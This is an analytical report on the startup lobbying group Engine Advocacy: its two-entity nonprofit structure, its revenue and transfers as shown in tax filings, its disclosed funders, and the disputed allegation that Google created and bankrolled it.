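# Engine Advocacy: its funding, nonprofit structure and ties to investors and large technology companies

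## How Engine is organised and how money moves between its two arms

Engine is a small policy group in Washington, DC, that speaks for technology startups in debates over internet and innovation policy. It has been active since 2011. On its website, Engine describes a network of thousands of startups across the country, most of which can't afford lobbyists or a trade association. It also names technology companies and philanthropic organisations there as its supporters. Its staff bring founders to meet members of Congress, publish research on the obstacles startups face, and take positions on patents, privacy, broadband, investment rules, artificial intelligence and websites' legal liability for what their users post.

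Engine consists of two legal entities, a lobbying nonprofit called Engine Advocacy and a charity called Engine Foundation. They share an executive director, an office and a bookkeeping firm, and most of the charity's recent income has come from the lobbying arm. Transfers between the two make it harder to work out how much outside money Engine receives, because the same donated dollar can be counted as income by both.

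### What each kind of nonprofit may do

Section 501(c) of the US tax code exempts about thirty types of organisation from income tax, and an organisation's type determines how much political activity it may engage in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under I.R.C. Section 501(c)* (2024).

Engine Advocacy is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare", organisation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets such a group do any amount of lobbying, even as its sole or primary activity, as long as the legislation is relevant to its programmes. A 501(c)(4) may also take part in election campaigns if that is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service. Donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions.

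A 501(c)(4) must also serve a community, not just its own members. The IRS says, for example, that a group representing the tenants of one apartment complex does not qualify, but a group promoting the legal rights of all tenants in a community may. By that logic, an organisation working for startups in general fits the category, while one working only for the companies that fund it would look more like a trade association, which falls under 501(c)(6).

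Engine Foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can deduct their gifts and its lobbying must stay limited. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS judges this case by case, considering money spent and the hours of paid staff and volunteers. A charity that exceeds the limit can lose its exemption and owe tax on all its income. Charities can instead elect a test with numerical limits, which the IRS sets out in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The test allows a charity to spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its spending on exempt purposes and 15 percent of the next $500,000, with a total cap of $1 million regardless of the charity's size. Engine Foundation spent $453,162 in 2024. If it had elected this test and all of that spending counted, it could have spent about $90,600 on lobbying. It reported no lobbying on its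 2022 return.

An advocacy group needs a 501(c)(4) to lobby without limit, and a charity to receive tax-deductible gifts or grants from foundations that give only to charities. It also has reason to set up both early, because a charity that loses its exemption over lobbying cannot afterwards qualify as a 501(c)(4). The pairing is common among American advocacy groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Sierra Club, which each have a sister charity.

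### Three entities since 2012

Engine has had three entities, though only two now matter. The group began its work in 2011, and Engine Advocacy dates from 2012. The IRS ruled on Engine Advocacy's exemption in November 2013, according to PlainCharity, a site that copies the IRS's master file of exempt organisations. The first charity, Engine Research Foundation, dates from 2013. The second, Engine Foundation, dates from 2017, and PlainCharity lists its IRS ruling as September 2018.

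In 2017 Engine Research Foundation had revenue of $586,684 and spent about $404,000 on wages. A year later it had no employees. In its 2018 return it reported a grant of $124,391 to Engine Foundation, a new charity, and "no other activities." Its revenue that year was $127,118, of which $96,000 came from Engine Advocacy. Engine Advocacy also gave $478,054 directly to Engine Foundation. Some money may therefore have passed from Engine Advocacy through Engine Research Foundation to Engine Foundation within the year. Engine Research Foundation ended the year with $53,759 in the bank and debts of the same amount, probably the unpaid part of its grant.

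A charity-lookup page titled *Engine Research Foundation*, which copies IRS data as of July 2022, lists the old charity's exemption as revoked on 15 May 2022. The page is a second-hand source, but the date is consistent with IRS rules. The IRS automatically revokes an organisation's exemption if it files no return for three years in a row, with effect from the day the third return is due. The last return on the page is for 2018, and a charity that filed nothing for 2019, 2020 or 2021 would have missed its third deadline on 15 May 2022. It looks like the charity stopped filing after its money had moved elsewhere, and nothing about the revocation suggests a penalty for misconduct. The charity may have regained its exemption since, because the IRS accepts applications for reinstatement, including retroactive ones.

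### Counting the money once

Engine Advocacy took in $812,360 in 2024, all but $2,360 of it in contributions. Its return for that year lists a single grant, $374,468 to Engine Foundation, its charitable arm, for "general support." Engine Foundation's 2024 return reports total revenue of $461,755, so the grant made up about 81 percent of that revenue and other sources supplied about $87,000.

Adding the two revenue figures gives $1,274,115, which is too high. The $374,468 is in that sum twice, first as a gift from outside donors to Engine Advocacy and then as a gift from Engine Advocacy to its sister. Subtracting it once gives the money that came in from outside:

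$812,360 + $461,755 − $374,468 = $899,647

Excluding the grant from one arm to the other, Engine took in about $900,000, roughly nine-tenths of it through Engine Advocacy. The two arms reported expenses of $974,984 and $453,162, but adding these counts the grant twice, once when the first arm pays it and again when the second spends it. Engine as a whole spent about $1.05 million and ran a deficit of some $154,000.

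In 2023 Engine Advocacy had revenue of $1,376,233 and made grants of $458,792, while Engine Foundation reported revenue of $618,664 on its return for that year. If all of Engine Advocacy's grants went to the Foundation, as they did in 2024, they made up 74 percent of the Foundation's revenue, and the two organisations together had about $1.54 million in outside income. On these numbers, Engine's outside income fell by about two-fifths in a year. The Foundation already relied on such grants in 2018, when Engine Advocacy and the old charity supplied about 82 percent of the contributions it received.

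These percentages are approximate because the two arms may use different accounting methods. Engine Advocacy reported using cash accounting in 2024, which records a gift when the money arrives. Engine Foundation reported using accrual accounting in its 2022 return, which records a gift when a donor commits to it. A grant agreed in December and paid in January could therefore appear in different years on the two arms' returns.

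Engine Advocacy's accounts are labelled as cash-basis, but that is doubtful because they list receivables of $560,000 at the start of 2024 and $407,000 at the end. Strict cash accounts exclude money that hasn't arrived. Judging by the change in its bank balance, donors seem to have paid in about $963,000 during the year, compared with reported contributions of $810,000. Some of the apparent collapse in 2024 may therefore reflect when Engine Advocacy booked its pledges.

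### Engine Advocacy's revenue since 2013

The longer series comes from *Engine Advocacy*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings. It covers only the lobbying arm, and its spending column includes that arm's grants to the charities.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $848,769 | $757,793 | $90,976 |
| 2014 | $1,473,118 | $1,547,513 | $16,581 |
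| 2015 | $1,489,230 | $1,408,285 | $98,873 |
| 2016 | $717,502 | $742,637 | $76,018 |
| 2017 | $1,599,733 | $812,008 | $863,742 |
| 2018 | $818,605 | $1,270,573 | $411,774 |
| 2019 | $1,253,205 | $920,758 | $744,616 |
| 2020 | $1,159,809 | $1,049,664 | $854,761 |
| 2021 | $1,095,055 | $973,737 | $976,079 |
| 2022 | $1,120,780 | $1,084,750 | $1,012,109 |
| 2023 | $1,376,233 | $1,226,594 | $1,161,748 |
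| 2024 | $812,360 | $974,984 | $999,124 |

Engine Advocacy's revenue has no upward trend. It has averaged a little under $1.15 million a year. It was lowest in 2016 and highest in 2017, and 2024 was the second-lowest of the twelve years. Contributions made up at least 99.6 percent of revenue every year. The organisation has no income from fees or sales, so it depends on what donors give each year.

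Engine Advocacy's reserves have grown. Until 2016 it finished each year with less than $100,000 in net assets. In 2017 it took in nearly twice what it spent. It drew down more than half of that surplus in 2018, when it paid consultants $515,375. The 2018 return lists two of them. Geer Strategies received $270,000 for public relations, and Franklin Square Group received $130,000 for "strategic communications." Since 2021 Engine Advocacy has held roughly a year's spending in reserve, so one poor year would not immediately threaten it.

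ProPublica's series of Engine's tax returns ends with 2024. Engine's executive director signed that return on 12 November 2025, so the 2025 return would be signed in mid-November 2026 if it follows the same timetable.

### One staff on two payrolls

Kate Tummarello, the executive director, earned $220,000 in 2024, before benefits. Engine Advocacy paid $88,000 of it for 16 hours a week, and Engine Foundation paid $132,000 for 24 hours, so her pay and hours were both split 40 percent to 60 percent. Each arm's tax return also lists what the other arm paid her, so adding all the figures from both returns would count her salary twice.

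The policy staff sit almost entirely on the lobbying side. Nathan Lindfors, the policy director, worked 39 hours a week for Engine Advocacy and one for the Foundation, and Jennifer Weinhart, a senior policy adviser, split the week 36 to 4. The director's time has moved around much more, as the two arms' returns for 2020 to 2024 record:

| Year | Weekly hours, Engine Advocacy | Weekly hours, Engine Foundation |
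|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 30 |
| 2021 | 34 | 6 |
| 2022 | 8 | 32 |
| 2023 | 10 | 30 |
| 2024 | 16 | 24 |

Engine does not explain in these filings why the charity's share of the director's week fell to six hours in 2021 and then rose to 32. The work may have changed that much. The split also determines which arm bears the cost of the group's highest-paid employee, and it is based on Engine's own record of the director's time.

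In 2024 Engine Advocacy valued shared staff at $407,476 and shared office space at $33,109, both based on time spent. The $33,109 equals Engine Advocacy's entire bill for premises, and the organisation reported no reimbursements in either direction, so each arm seems to pay its own share of the common costs. These amounts are not further transfers on top of the grant. The distinction between a grant and shared payroll was less clear in 2018, when Engine Advocacy gave "cash payroll" as the method for its $478,054 grant, which suggests that some of the grant was paid as wages.

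The filings contain some inconsistencies and gaps, as is common in a very small organisation. For 2023, Engine Foundation reported paying Tummarello $126,910, while Engine Advocacy reported that the Foundation paid her $181,300. Engine Advocacy's itemised grants for 2018 add up to $574,054, but its stated total is $562,311. Engine Advocacy's 2024 accounts and the Foundation's 2022 accounts were not independently audited. These problems are too small to change the overall picture of where the money goes, but they are a reason not to treat any figure as accurate to the last few thousand dollars.

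### What the arrangement permits

A 501(c)(4) may lawfully make grants to a charity, and paired nonprofits commonly fund one another. Engine Advocacy may lobby without limit but Engine Foundation may lobby only a little, so a grant from Engine Advocacy to the Foundation puts the money under stricter rules. Grants in the other direction would need more scrutiny, because tax-deductible gifts could end up paying for lobbying.

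The arrangement lets a company support both kinds of work with one gift. A gift to Engine Advocacy can pay for meetings about a bill and, through the grant, for the Foundation's projects, such as a series of founder profiles, research on what differing state privacy laws cost startups, and Congressional Startup Day, when members of Congress meet founders from their districts. Because the grant is for general support, no public record shows which gift paid for which project. Engine Foundation has also said that its research ["informs our advocacy"]. Donors to a lobbying organisation therefore mostly pay for the Foundation's studies, and that organisation may then use the studies in its lobbying.

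Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists the Foundation as a subordinate of Engine Advocacy, but Engine Advocacy describes it in the 2024 return as related and not controlled. In practice the two are closely linked. Julie Samuels and Derek Parham sat on both boards in 2022, and Samuels is married to Josh Mendelsohn, another director of both organisations. Engine Advocacy also supplies four-fifths of the Foundation's revenue, so it can influence the Foundation without formal control.

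Even if one arm influences the other, that doesn't show whether anyone outside Engine influences either. The transfers would look the same whether Engine Advocacy's $810,000 in contributions came from a hundred small companies or two very large ones, and the public copy of its return omits the names of its large donors.

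## Who is known to fund Engine and what its filings leave out

Public sources identify fifteen companies, foundations and other groups that have supported Engine at some point. Most of the names come from the donors themselves or from what Engine told a reporter in 2018. The sources give a cash figure for only three of the fifteen. Engine Advocacy took in about $13.8 million from 2013 to 2024, and people outside Engine can trace only a small fraction of that money to particular donors.

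| Supporter | Evidence | Date of evidence | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own list; Engine's confirmation | 2025 | Not given |
| Amazon | Its own list | 2025 | $10,000 or more |
| Meta (formerly Facebook) | Engine's statement; its own list of groups it worked with | 2018; 2025 | Not given |
| Apple, T-Mobile, Sprint, Etsy, Bloomberg | Engine's statement | 2018 | Not given |
| Yelp | Engine's statement; Yelp's own remark | 2018 | Not given |
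| Koch Foundation, Knight Foundation | Engine's statement | 2018 | Not given |
| Stand Together Trust | Its own article | 2021 | Not given |
| Kauffman Foundation | Grant record; Engine's annual report | 2023 | $120,000 |
| Consumer Technology Association | Grant record | Undated | $10,000 |
| Hattery | Press report | Before mid-2013 | Office space and one salary |

### What the large companies disclose

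Google has the longest documented history as a funder. *The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018), a report by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, says Google had acknowledged funding Engine every year since 2013, and calls Engine little more than a creation of Google. Engine Advocacy is still on Google's 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*. Google describes the list as the groups that get the "most substantial contributions" from its US policy team, but gives no amounts. That description is weak evidence that Engine's contribution is large, because the list has several hundred names, including the Rotary Club of San Bruno and the Chicago Football Classic.

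Google sets out its current policy on its *Transparency* page, last updated in February 2026. It says that supporting a group doesn't mean endorsing its whole agenda. Google forbids 501(c)(4) organisations to spend its money on "political expenditures", states this in a letter with every payment, and reserves the right to stop paying if they break this rule. It covers lobbying separately on the same page, so the ban probably concerns elections and leaves Engine Advocacy free to lobby with Google's money.

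Google also paid for at least one study that Engine released, a 2013 report on Europe's high-tech sector by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. The researchers thanked Google on the cover page for funding the report, according to The Intercept's May 2018 article *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google*. Google may have paid the researchers directly, in which case the money never passed through Engine's accounts.

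Amazon is the only one of these companies that discloses a minimum for its payments. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists Engine Advocacy among the groups that its public policy office paid $10,000 or more that year. That minimum is about 1 percent of the contributions Engine Advocacy received in 2024, but the actual payment could be many times larger. A shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, a network of investors, counted 676 groups on Amazon's list for 2024 and criticised the company for leaving out the amounts.

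Amazon is franker than Google about why it gives. It says that many of the groups it pays lobby indirectly on its behalf, and that it expects its support to "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests." This shows that Amazon regards such payments as part of its lobbying effort, but it is weak evidence about Engine because the statement covers the whole list of groups, including dozens of local chambers of commerce.

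Meta's disclosure is vaguer. It includes Engine Advocacy on a "representative list" of third-party groups it worked with in 2025, and says it sometimes supports such groups' events. Working with a group might involve a large gift, a sponsored reception or no money at all. Meta, then called Facebook, funded Engine at some point before mid-2018, but the current list does not establish that it still does.

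Apple and Microsoft do not list Engine, but this is weak evidence that they don't fund it, because their lists cover other kinds of organisation. Apple's *Public Policy Advocacy* page lists the trade associations the company belonged to in 2025. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24*, the latest such list on its *Public policy engagement* page, covers only 501(c)(6) groups, and Engine Advocacy is a 501(c)(4). Microsoft also gives a payment band for each association, such as $100,000 to $499,000, and reports how much of the money went on non-deductible expenses, which include lobbying. Google, Amazon and Meta could publish the same details about their payments to Engine.

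### The funders Engine named in 2018

Engine gave its fullest public account of its donors to The Intercept, which was reporting on the watchdog's accusations. Besides Google, it named Apple, Facebook, T-Mobile, Sprint, Etsy, Bloomberg, Yelp and the Koch and Knight foundations. It would not give figures or a complete list. Evan Engstrom, then executive director, said Engine was proud of its funding from companies "both large and small, including Google."

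These funders don't share one commercial interest. T-Mobile and Sprint ran mobile networks, Etsy runs a marketplace for small sellers, and Yelp was one of Google's most vocal critics. But Engine was responding to a charge that it depended on Google, so it had good reason to present as varied a list as it could. The list also doesn't show how much or how often each company gave, so one of them could have supplied most of the money.

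Engine has since become less specific about who funds it. On its website, Engine says it operates independently of its funders but doesn't name them. In the opening letter of Engine's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), the current director, Kate Tummarello, thanks funders as a group.

Stand Together Trust has confirmed that it supports Engine. The Trust belongs to Stand Together, a network that also includes the Charles Koch Foundation. Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy* describes two projects. The first, from 2017, was "Nuts and Bolts", a series of briefings where congressional staff used finger-painting to learn how encryption works and tried deciding which posts a website should remove. In 2020 the Trust also began paying for research, including a 2021 study of the startup economy and another on the cost of content moderation. The article gives no amounts,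 and because it dates from 2021, the Trust may have stopped giving since.

### Grants that other nonprofits report

A nonprofit must list the grants it makes, as The Intercept's *Business Group Spending on Lobbying in Washington Is at Least Double* (2019) explains. A foundation's return can therefore list a gift to Engine that Engine's own return omits. Cause IQ, which gathers such records, shows two outside grants to Engine Foundation.

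The larger grant is $120,000 from the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation to educate policymakers about the barriers that founders from underrepresented groups face. Engine describes a two-year grant, due to end in June 2024, that paid for quarterly meetings with founders. In 2023 it met with immigrant, LGBTQ+, women and rural founders. If $120,000 was the whole grant, it came to about $60,000 a year, or a tenth of the 2023 revenue of Engine's Foundation. The Foundation's income from sources other than Engine Advocacy fell from roughly $160,000 in 2023 to $87,000 in 2024, and the end of this grant may explain part of the drop.

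The other grant is $10,000 for general support from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group for the electronics industry. Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple all list the association, so some of their money may reach Engine indirectly. Engine has also received in-kind help from another trade group that all four companies list, the Computer and Communications Industry Association. In January 2023 Engine published a study, written with that association, of the free and low-cost software that startups use. The association contributed its research on cost savings, and Engine surveyed startups in its network.

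Grant records cover only grants made by nonprofits. Companies do not publish their tax returns, so a direct gift from Google or Amazon does not appear in these records. Trade associations can also avoid listing payments to allied groups by using arrangements that tax experts told The Intercept resemble consulting contracts. Engine Advocacy reports no income from fees, so there is no sign that it received money that way.

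### Investors, an incubator and advisers

Engine's earliest known backer was Hattery, a startup incubator that Engine's three founders ran. According to The Intercept, Engine began in Hattery's office, and Hattery paid the salary of Mike McGeary, Engine's political strategist. Neither the value of the office space nor McGeary's salary is public. Google bought Hattery in the summer of 2013 and hired most of its employees, but the advocacy and communications team went to Engine.

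Engine says Google never directly paid any of its staff. That is consistent with Hattery's support, since Hattery was the founders' own business until Google bought it. The article does not say when Hattery stopped paying McGeary. Hattery's help is good evidence that Engine grew out of an investment business, but it would count as a subsidy from Google only if it continued after the purchase.

There is little evidence that other investors have given Engine money. The funders Engine named in 2018 and the grantmakers that Cause IQ found don't include SV Angel, a San Francisco firm that backs very young companies, or 500 Startups, an accelerator that gives startups money and training. Both would be natural donors to a startup lobby, and either might have given without leaving a record, because investment firms don't publish their donations.

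Two investors sat on Engine's advisory board in 2018. Brad Feld was a venture capitalist at the Foundry Group, and Hunter Walk was a former Google employee who had bought startups for the company. The Intercept reports no donation from either man. Advisers lend a group their expertise and name, and may hope to influence it, without donating. Feld still had a stake in the policies Engine works on, because he had invested in AdMeld and Revolv, two startups that Google later bought.

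### Members who pay no dues

Engine used to publish a list of "members", but joining did not require a payment. Companies signed up through a web form, which Campaign for Accountability says both Google and Engine circulated. The list included Google, Facebook, Twitter, Netflix, Uber and LinkedIn. Engine told The Intercept that the list was left over from an old version of its website and could not be reached from the homepage.

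Engine's membership list is a poor guide to its funding, since it may have included startups that never gave money and left out large donors. Yelp's policy chief, Luther Lowe, said the company was technically a member but added, "I don't think we've given them money in a while."

Startups in Engine's network have no formal power over it either. They can advise Engine, but they can't vote out its directors. In its 2024 return, as reproduced by Siviq, a site that displays nonprofits' filings, Engine Advocacy reported that it had no members, that no one else could elect its board, and that the board's decisions didn't need anyone else's approval. It also reported no membership dues.

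### What the tax returns withhold

Nonprofits report their large donors, generally those who give $5,000 or more in a year, on Schedule B of Form 990. The rest of the return is public, but groups such as Engine can withhold the donors' names and addresses. In the electronic copies of Engine's returns on Siviq, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces each donor's name, address and gift.

Until 2020, 501(c)(4) organisations such as Engine Advocacy had to give the IRS the names of their large donors. Final regulations issued in May of that year ended this requirement. Engine Advocacy must still report the size of each large gift to the IRS and keep the donors' names in its own records, while Engine Foundation, as a charity, must still send the names too. The IRS may therefore no longer know who funds Engine Advocacy. The public had no right to see the names even before the change.

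IRS instructions generally require a nonprofit to show the public how much each large donor gave, unless the figure would identify the donor. Engine Advocacy says it provides its Form 990 on written request. Even with the names removed, a copy should show how many large gifts it received and how big they were, and therefore whether it depends on a few donors or many.

Other parts of the 2024 return suggest that Engine Advocacy has few donors. Contributions came to exactly $810,000, a round total that hundreds of small gifts would be unlikely to produce. The organisation used no professional fundraiser and reported no income from fundraising events. It spent only $13,200 on fundraising, which is 15 percent of the salary it paid Tummarello, or between two and three hours of her week. An organisation can raise $810,000 with so little effort if a few regular donors renew their support each year.

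Outsiders have few ways to check the unaudited accounts. Engine Advocacy states in its 2024 return that it does not make its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements public. Federal tax law does not require it to publish them.

### What the public support test shows

The best evidence of how concentrated Engine's funding has been comes from its first charity, Engine Research Foundation. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. Each donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support, unless the donor is a government body or another publicly supported charity.

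Engine Research Foundation received $2,828,941 from 2014 to 2018, according to its 2018 return on Siviq. The calculation runs as follows:

Limit per donor: 2% × $2,828,941 = $56,579

Public support: $2,828,941 − $2,447,671 in excess gifts = $381,270

Public share: $381,270 ÷ $2,828,941 = 13.5%

A donor who gave $500,000 over the five years would count for only $56,579, and the other $443,421 would be part of the excess. At 13.5 percent, the charity was far below one third, so it relied on an alternative test, under which 10 percent is enough if other circumstances show that a charity serves the public and seeks its support. In its explanation to the IRS, it cited a diverse board, research open to everyone, continuing efforts to find new donors, and past support from "a range of different organizations, companies, and individuals."

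The same figures imply that no more than six donors exceeded the limit. Each donor above it adds $56,579 to public support, so seven would add $396,053, which is more public support than the charity had. Donors above the limit supplied between 89 percent (if there was one) and 99 percent (if there were six) of everything the charity received in those five years.

Google could be one of the six, but so could the Knight Foundation, the Koch Foundation or Engine Advocacy itself. The limit applies to a grant from a 501(c)(4), so if Engine Advocacy gave heavily to the charity, much of the excess would be money transferred between Engine's two organizations. Engine Advocacy might have received that money from more donors than the test suggests. The only grant on record from Engine Advocacy to the charity in those years is $96,000 in 2018.

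The excess is harder to interpret because Engine Research Foundation's return wrongly described Engine Advocacy as a 501(c)(3). If the preparer made the same mistake in the support test and treated Engine Advocacy as a publicly supported charity, its grants would have counted in full as public support. In that case, the grants could not have exceeded $381,270, and all the excess would have come from other donors. On these figures, Google's share of the foundation's money could have been anywhere from zero to 89 percent.

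## The charge that Engine was built by Google, and Engine's answer

When Engine launched in 2011, it told reporters that it would be a counterweight to the lobbying of large companies such as Google. In May 2018 the watchdog Campaign for Accountability alleged that a manager in Google's policy office had created Engine with former Google employees, and that Google had since used it to lobby in the name of startups. In the watchdog's press release, *CfA Releases Report Showing “Startup” Lobbying Group Engine Deeply Tied to Google* (2018), its executive director, Daniel Stevens, said that Engine was "parroting Google's positions" while taking the company's donations.

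Engine and Google reject this conclusion but dispute few of the facts. Engine agrees that the Google manager helped it get started, and Google agrees that it gives Engine money. They deny that either fact compromises Engine's independence.

### The 2011 launch

The main document is an email that Paul Spinrad, a San Francisco-area writer, sent on 11 November 2011 to an engineer he hoped to interest in Engine. Spinrad wrote that Derek Slater of Google was "starting to pursue the big and exciting prospect" of a new group called Engine Advocacy. The email included an invitation to a launch party sponsored by Google and hosted by another group run by former Google employees. Guests had to reply to a google.com address that apparently belonged to one of Slater's colleagues in the policy office. The Intercept pointed out that Google reserves such addresses mainly for its employees. The colleague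 did not answer The Intercept's emails.

Slater also recruited members for Engine and promoted it on Google+, the company's social network. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, recommended Engine there on 15 December, a week after the party, in a post against two anti-piracy bills. Slater was running Google's campaign against those bills, and he says in his online biography that he organised "grassroots groups" for it. So Google's policy office had an obvious use for a startup group in late 2011.

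Engine replied that Slater was never a founder, never had a formal role and only helped the group get started. Engine thereby concedes most of what the email shows, and its reply does not settle whether he helped as part of his job, which matters more than his title. The sponsored party and the colleague's work address suggest that he did.

The email is weaker evidence that Engine was Slater's idea. Spinrad was passing on news about someone else's project, and the dates don't quite fit. Engine's Twitter account dates from September 2011, and Joshua To, one of Engine's founders, registered its first web address that month, about seven weeks before Spinrad described Slater as "starting" on the project. Perhaps Slater had worked with the founders from the beginning, or perhaps they had the idea and Google's policy staff joined in before the party. Google helped to launch Engine in either case,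 but it would make much sense to call Engine Google's creation only in the first.

Campaign for Accountability also reconstructed the order in which people followed Engine's new Twitter account. Not counting spam accounts, the eighth to eleventh followers were two Google policy executives, a consultant whose largest client was Google, and Slater. They evidently heard about Engine early, but following an account takes one click, and Senator Chuck Schumer's account had followed before all four.

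### Founders, directors and advisers

The two accounts differ on how many of Engine's three founders had worked at Google. Campaign for Accountability counts two, Josh Mendelsohn and To. The Intercept counts all three, adding Luis Arbulu. Campaign for Accountability doesn't name the third founder, but elsewhere it calls Mike McGeary, Engine's political strategist, a co-founder, so it may have counted him instead of Arbulu.

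| Person | Role at Engine by 2018 | Tie to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Mendelsohn | Founder and director | Employee, 2005 to 2009 |
| Joshua To | Founder | Employee, 2006 to 2010 and again from 2013 |
| Luis Arbulu | Founder | Former employee |
| Derek Parham | Director | Former employee; advised Songza, a company Google bought in 2014 |
| Marvin Ammori | Director | Longtime consultant |
| Peter Pappas | Senior adviser on intellectual property | Adviser on patents |
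| Evan Engstrom | Executive director | Came from a law firm that had Google as a client |

Pappas's tie is the clearest of these, because his consulting firm listed Google and Engine as clients at the same time, and he advised both on patents. An adviser in that position would find it awkward to recommend that Engine oppose Google on a patent bill. Ammori called Google his "largest and most established client" on a web page from early 2012, but by 2018 he was general counsel of another technology company, Protocol Labs.

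Engstrom's tie to Google is slight. Engine said he never worked on a Google case at the law firm, and nobody has produced evidence that he did. The watchdog also cites the fact that Slater and Julie Samuels, who became Engine's chief executive in 2014, had both worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Google has funded. This link is indirect, and by the same standard much of the American internet-policy world would be tied to Google.

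Past employment is weak evidence of present loyalty. Mendelsohn had left Google about two years before To registered Engine's web address, and To had left about a year before. People who leave a large company to work with startups may know its interests well and still disagree with it. The ties matter more on the board, which controls Engine. Of the six directors ProPublica lists for Engine Advocacy in 2018, four had a link to Google. Mendelsohn, Parham and Ammori had worked for it as employees or consultants, and Samuels was married to Mendelsohn. No public record shows how they voted.

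Engine's other reply was that Google never directly paid any of its staff. This rules out an arrangement in which Google employees ran Engine while on Google's payroll. But Google gave money to Engine, and Engine paid salaries out of its donations, so Google's money could still have helped fund those salaries indirectly.

### Shared lobbying firms

Both Engine and Google hired S-3 Group, a Washington lobbying firm. Campaign for Accountability cites the firm's reports for each client from the first quarter of 2016. Influence Explorer, a database of lobbying and political money, shows that S-3 registered to lobby for Google in February 2015 and was formerly called Shockey Scofield Solutions. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Engine Advocacy* lists both Jeff Shockey and John Scofield among Engine's lobbyists.

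The watchdog missed a longer overlap. Franklin Square Group lobbied for Engine from 2013 to 2018, according to ProPublica, and earned about $720,000, or $30,000 a quarter. That equals 11 percent of Engine Advocacy's spending over those six years. Engine Advocacy described its 2018 payments to the firm as "strategic communications" on its tax return, but in its filings for that year the firm reported lobbying Congress on privacy, patents, immigration and tax. The filings list the client as "Engine (formerly known as Hattery)". Hattery was the founders' startup incubator, and the listing suggests that it and Engine were barely separate in the early days.

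Franklin Square also worked for Google. ProPublica dates the end of that work to July 2019, six months after the firm formally stopped working for Engine. Google was already the firm's largest client in 2011, according to Influence Explorer's *Franklin Square Group*, but its $240,000 made up about a ninth of the firm's lobbying income up to September that year. Apple and Cisco were also clients.

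Sharing a lobbying firm with Google is weak evidence that Google controlled Engine, since lobbying firms that specialise in technology work for much of the industry. But a firm can't easily lobby for one client against another, so Engine would have needed its own staff or another firm to oppose Google in Congress. It did use at least one other firm. In a 2017 report to the U.S. Senate, TwinLogic Strategies said that it had lobbied for Engine Advocacy on diversity in the technology workforce and on science education. It did not state its fee.

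### Conventions, meetings and studies

In 2012 Google ran a free coffee shop at the Republican National Convention, with pamphlets for Engine Advocacy on a central rack. The Intercept reports that Google's booth at the Democratic convention also had an Engine display. Michelle Brook, an art director who worked on the project, wrote on her website that Engine "works in partnership with Google" to promote policies that help innovation. Brook was describing a design job and had no reason to embarrass anyone, but as a contractor she was probably repeating what her clients told her about the project rather than drawing on knowledge of who ran Engine. The Intercept's article contains no reply from Engine on this point.

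Mendelsohn also attended a White House meeting with Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, and an adviser on intellectual property, according to Campaign for Accountability. Allied groups often go to such meetings together. The meeting and the pamphlets are good evidence that Google and Engine cooperated openly on policy, which fits poorly with the watchdog's account of a company hiding its involvement.

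In December 2013, Engine released a KU Leuven study by four researchers, one of whom was an adviser to Engine. They openly acknowledged Google's funding. They found that high-tech workers had lower unemployment and substantially higher wages than other workers. The watchdog says these findings suited Google in its dealings with European regulators. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Google influenced the results.

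In 2013 Engine's charity spent $462,570 on several studies of privacy and high-tech employment, about 77 percent of its spending that year. The watchdog quotes the dollar figure but doesn't establish how much of the money, if any, came from Google.

### The $4.4 million

Campaign for Accountability reports that Engine's two arms received $4.4 million in contributions between 2013 and 2015. In a footnote it adds that Engine Advocacy passed $1.8 million to the charity in the same period. The revenue figures from ProPublica for Engine Advocacy and from Siviq's page *Engine Research Foundation* for the charity show whether the first figure counts that money twice:

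Engine Advocacy: $848,769 + $1,473,118 + $1,489,230 = $3,811,117

Engine Research Foundation: $585,072 + $744,519 + $972,828 = $2,302,419

Both arms: $6,113,536

Without the transfers: $6,113,536 − $1,800,000 = about $4.3 million

The $4.4 million therefore correctly excludes the transfers. The remaining gap is probably due to rounding. For example, a transfer of $1.75 million would round to $1.8 million and leave $4.36 million, which rounds to $4.4 million.

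Google's share of this money is unknown. Contributions of $50,000 a year would have been about 3 percent of the total, and $1 million a year would have been about two-thirds. The watchdog says the evidence suggests Google's lobbyists "bankrolled" Engine, but it has no payment figures to support that claim.

Engine Advocacy's transfers to the charity lower the limit on how much Google could have given it directly. Judging by the public support test alone, Google could have supplied up to 89 percent of the charity's income for 2014 to 2018. But Engine Advocacy's transfers up to 2015 were much larger than the charity's whole income for 2013, so roughly $1.2 million of them must have arrived in 2014 and 2015. Counting that sum, the $96,000 that Engine Advocacy gave in 2018 and the smaller gifts that the test implies, Google could have directly given at most somewhat under half. The charity also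 can't have counted Engine Advocacy's grants in full as public support, because its total public support was only $381,270.

Google may still have been the source of much more. Any money it gave Engine Advocacy could have reached the charity through these transfers, and nobody outside Engine can trace it.

### Oracle and the accuser

Campaign for Accountability had an undisclosed sponsor of its own. Roberts (2016) reported in *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* that the software company Oracle was paying for part of the watchdog's Google Transparency Project, an ongoing campaign to expose Google's conduct. Oracle was then fighting Google in court over Android, Google's phone operating system. Ken Glueck, an Oracle senior vice president, confirmed the payments and said Oracle was one of many contributors. Stevens, then the watchdog's deputy director, wouldn't name the others.

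Engstrom called the 2018 report "bizarre" and said that Oracle had funded it to further its dispute with Google. Google's spokesperson said that Engine was independent and that Google, unlike the watchdog, disclosed its support. The comparison is partly fair, but Google discloses only that it pays Engine, not how much.

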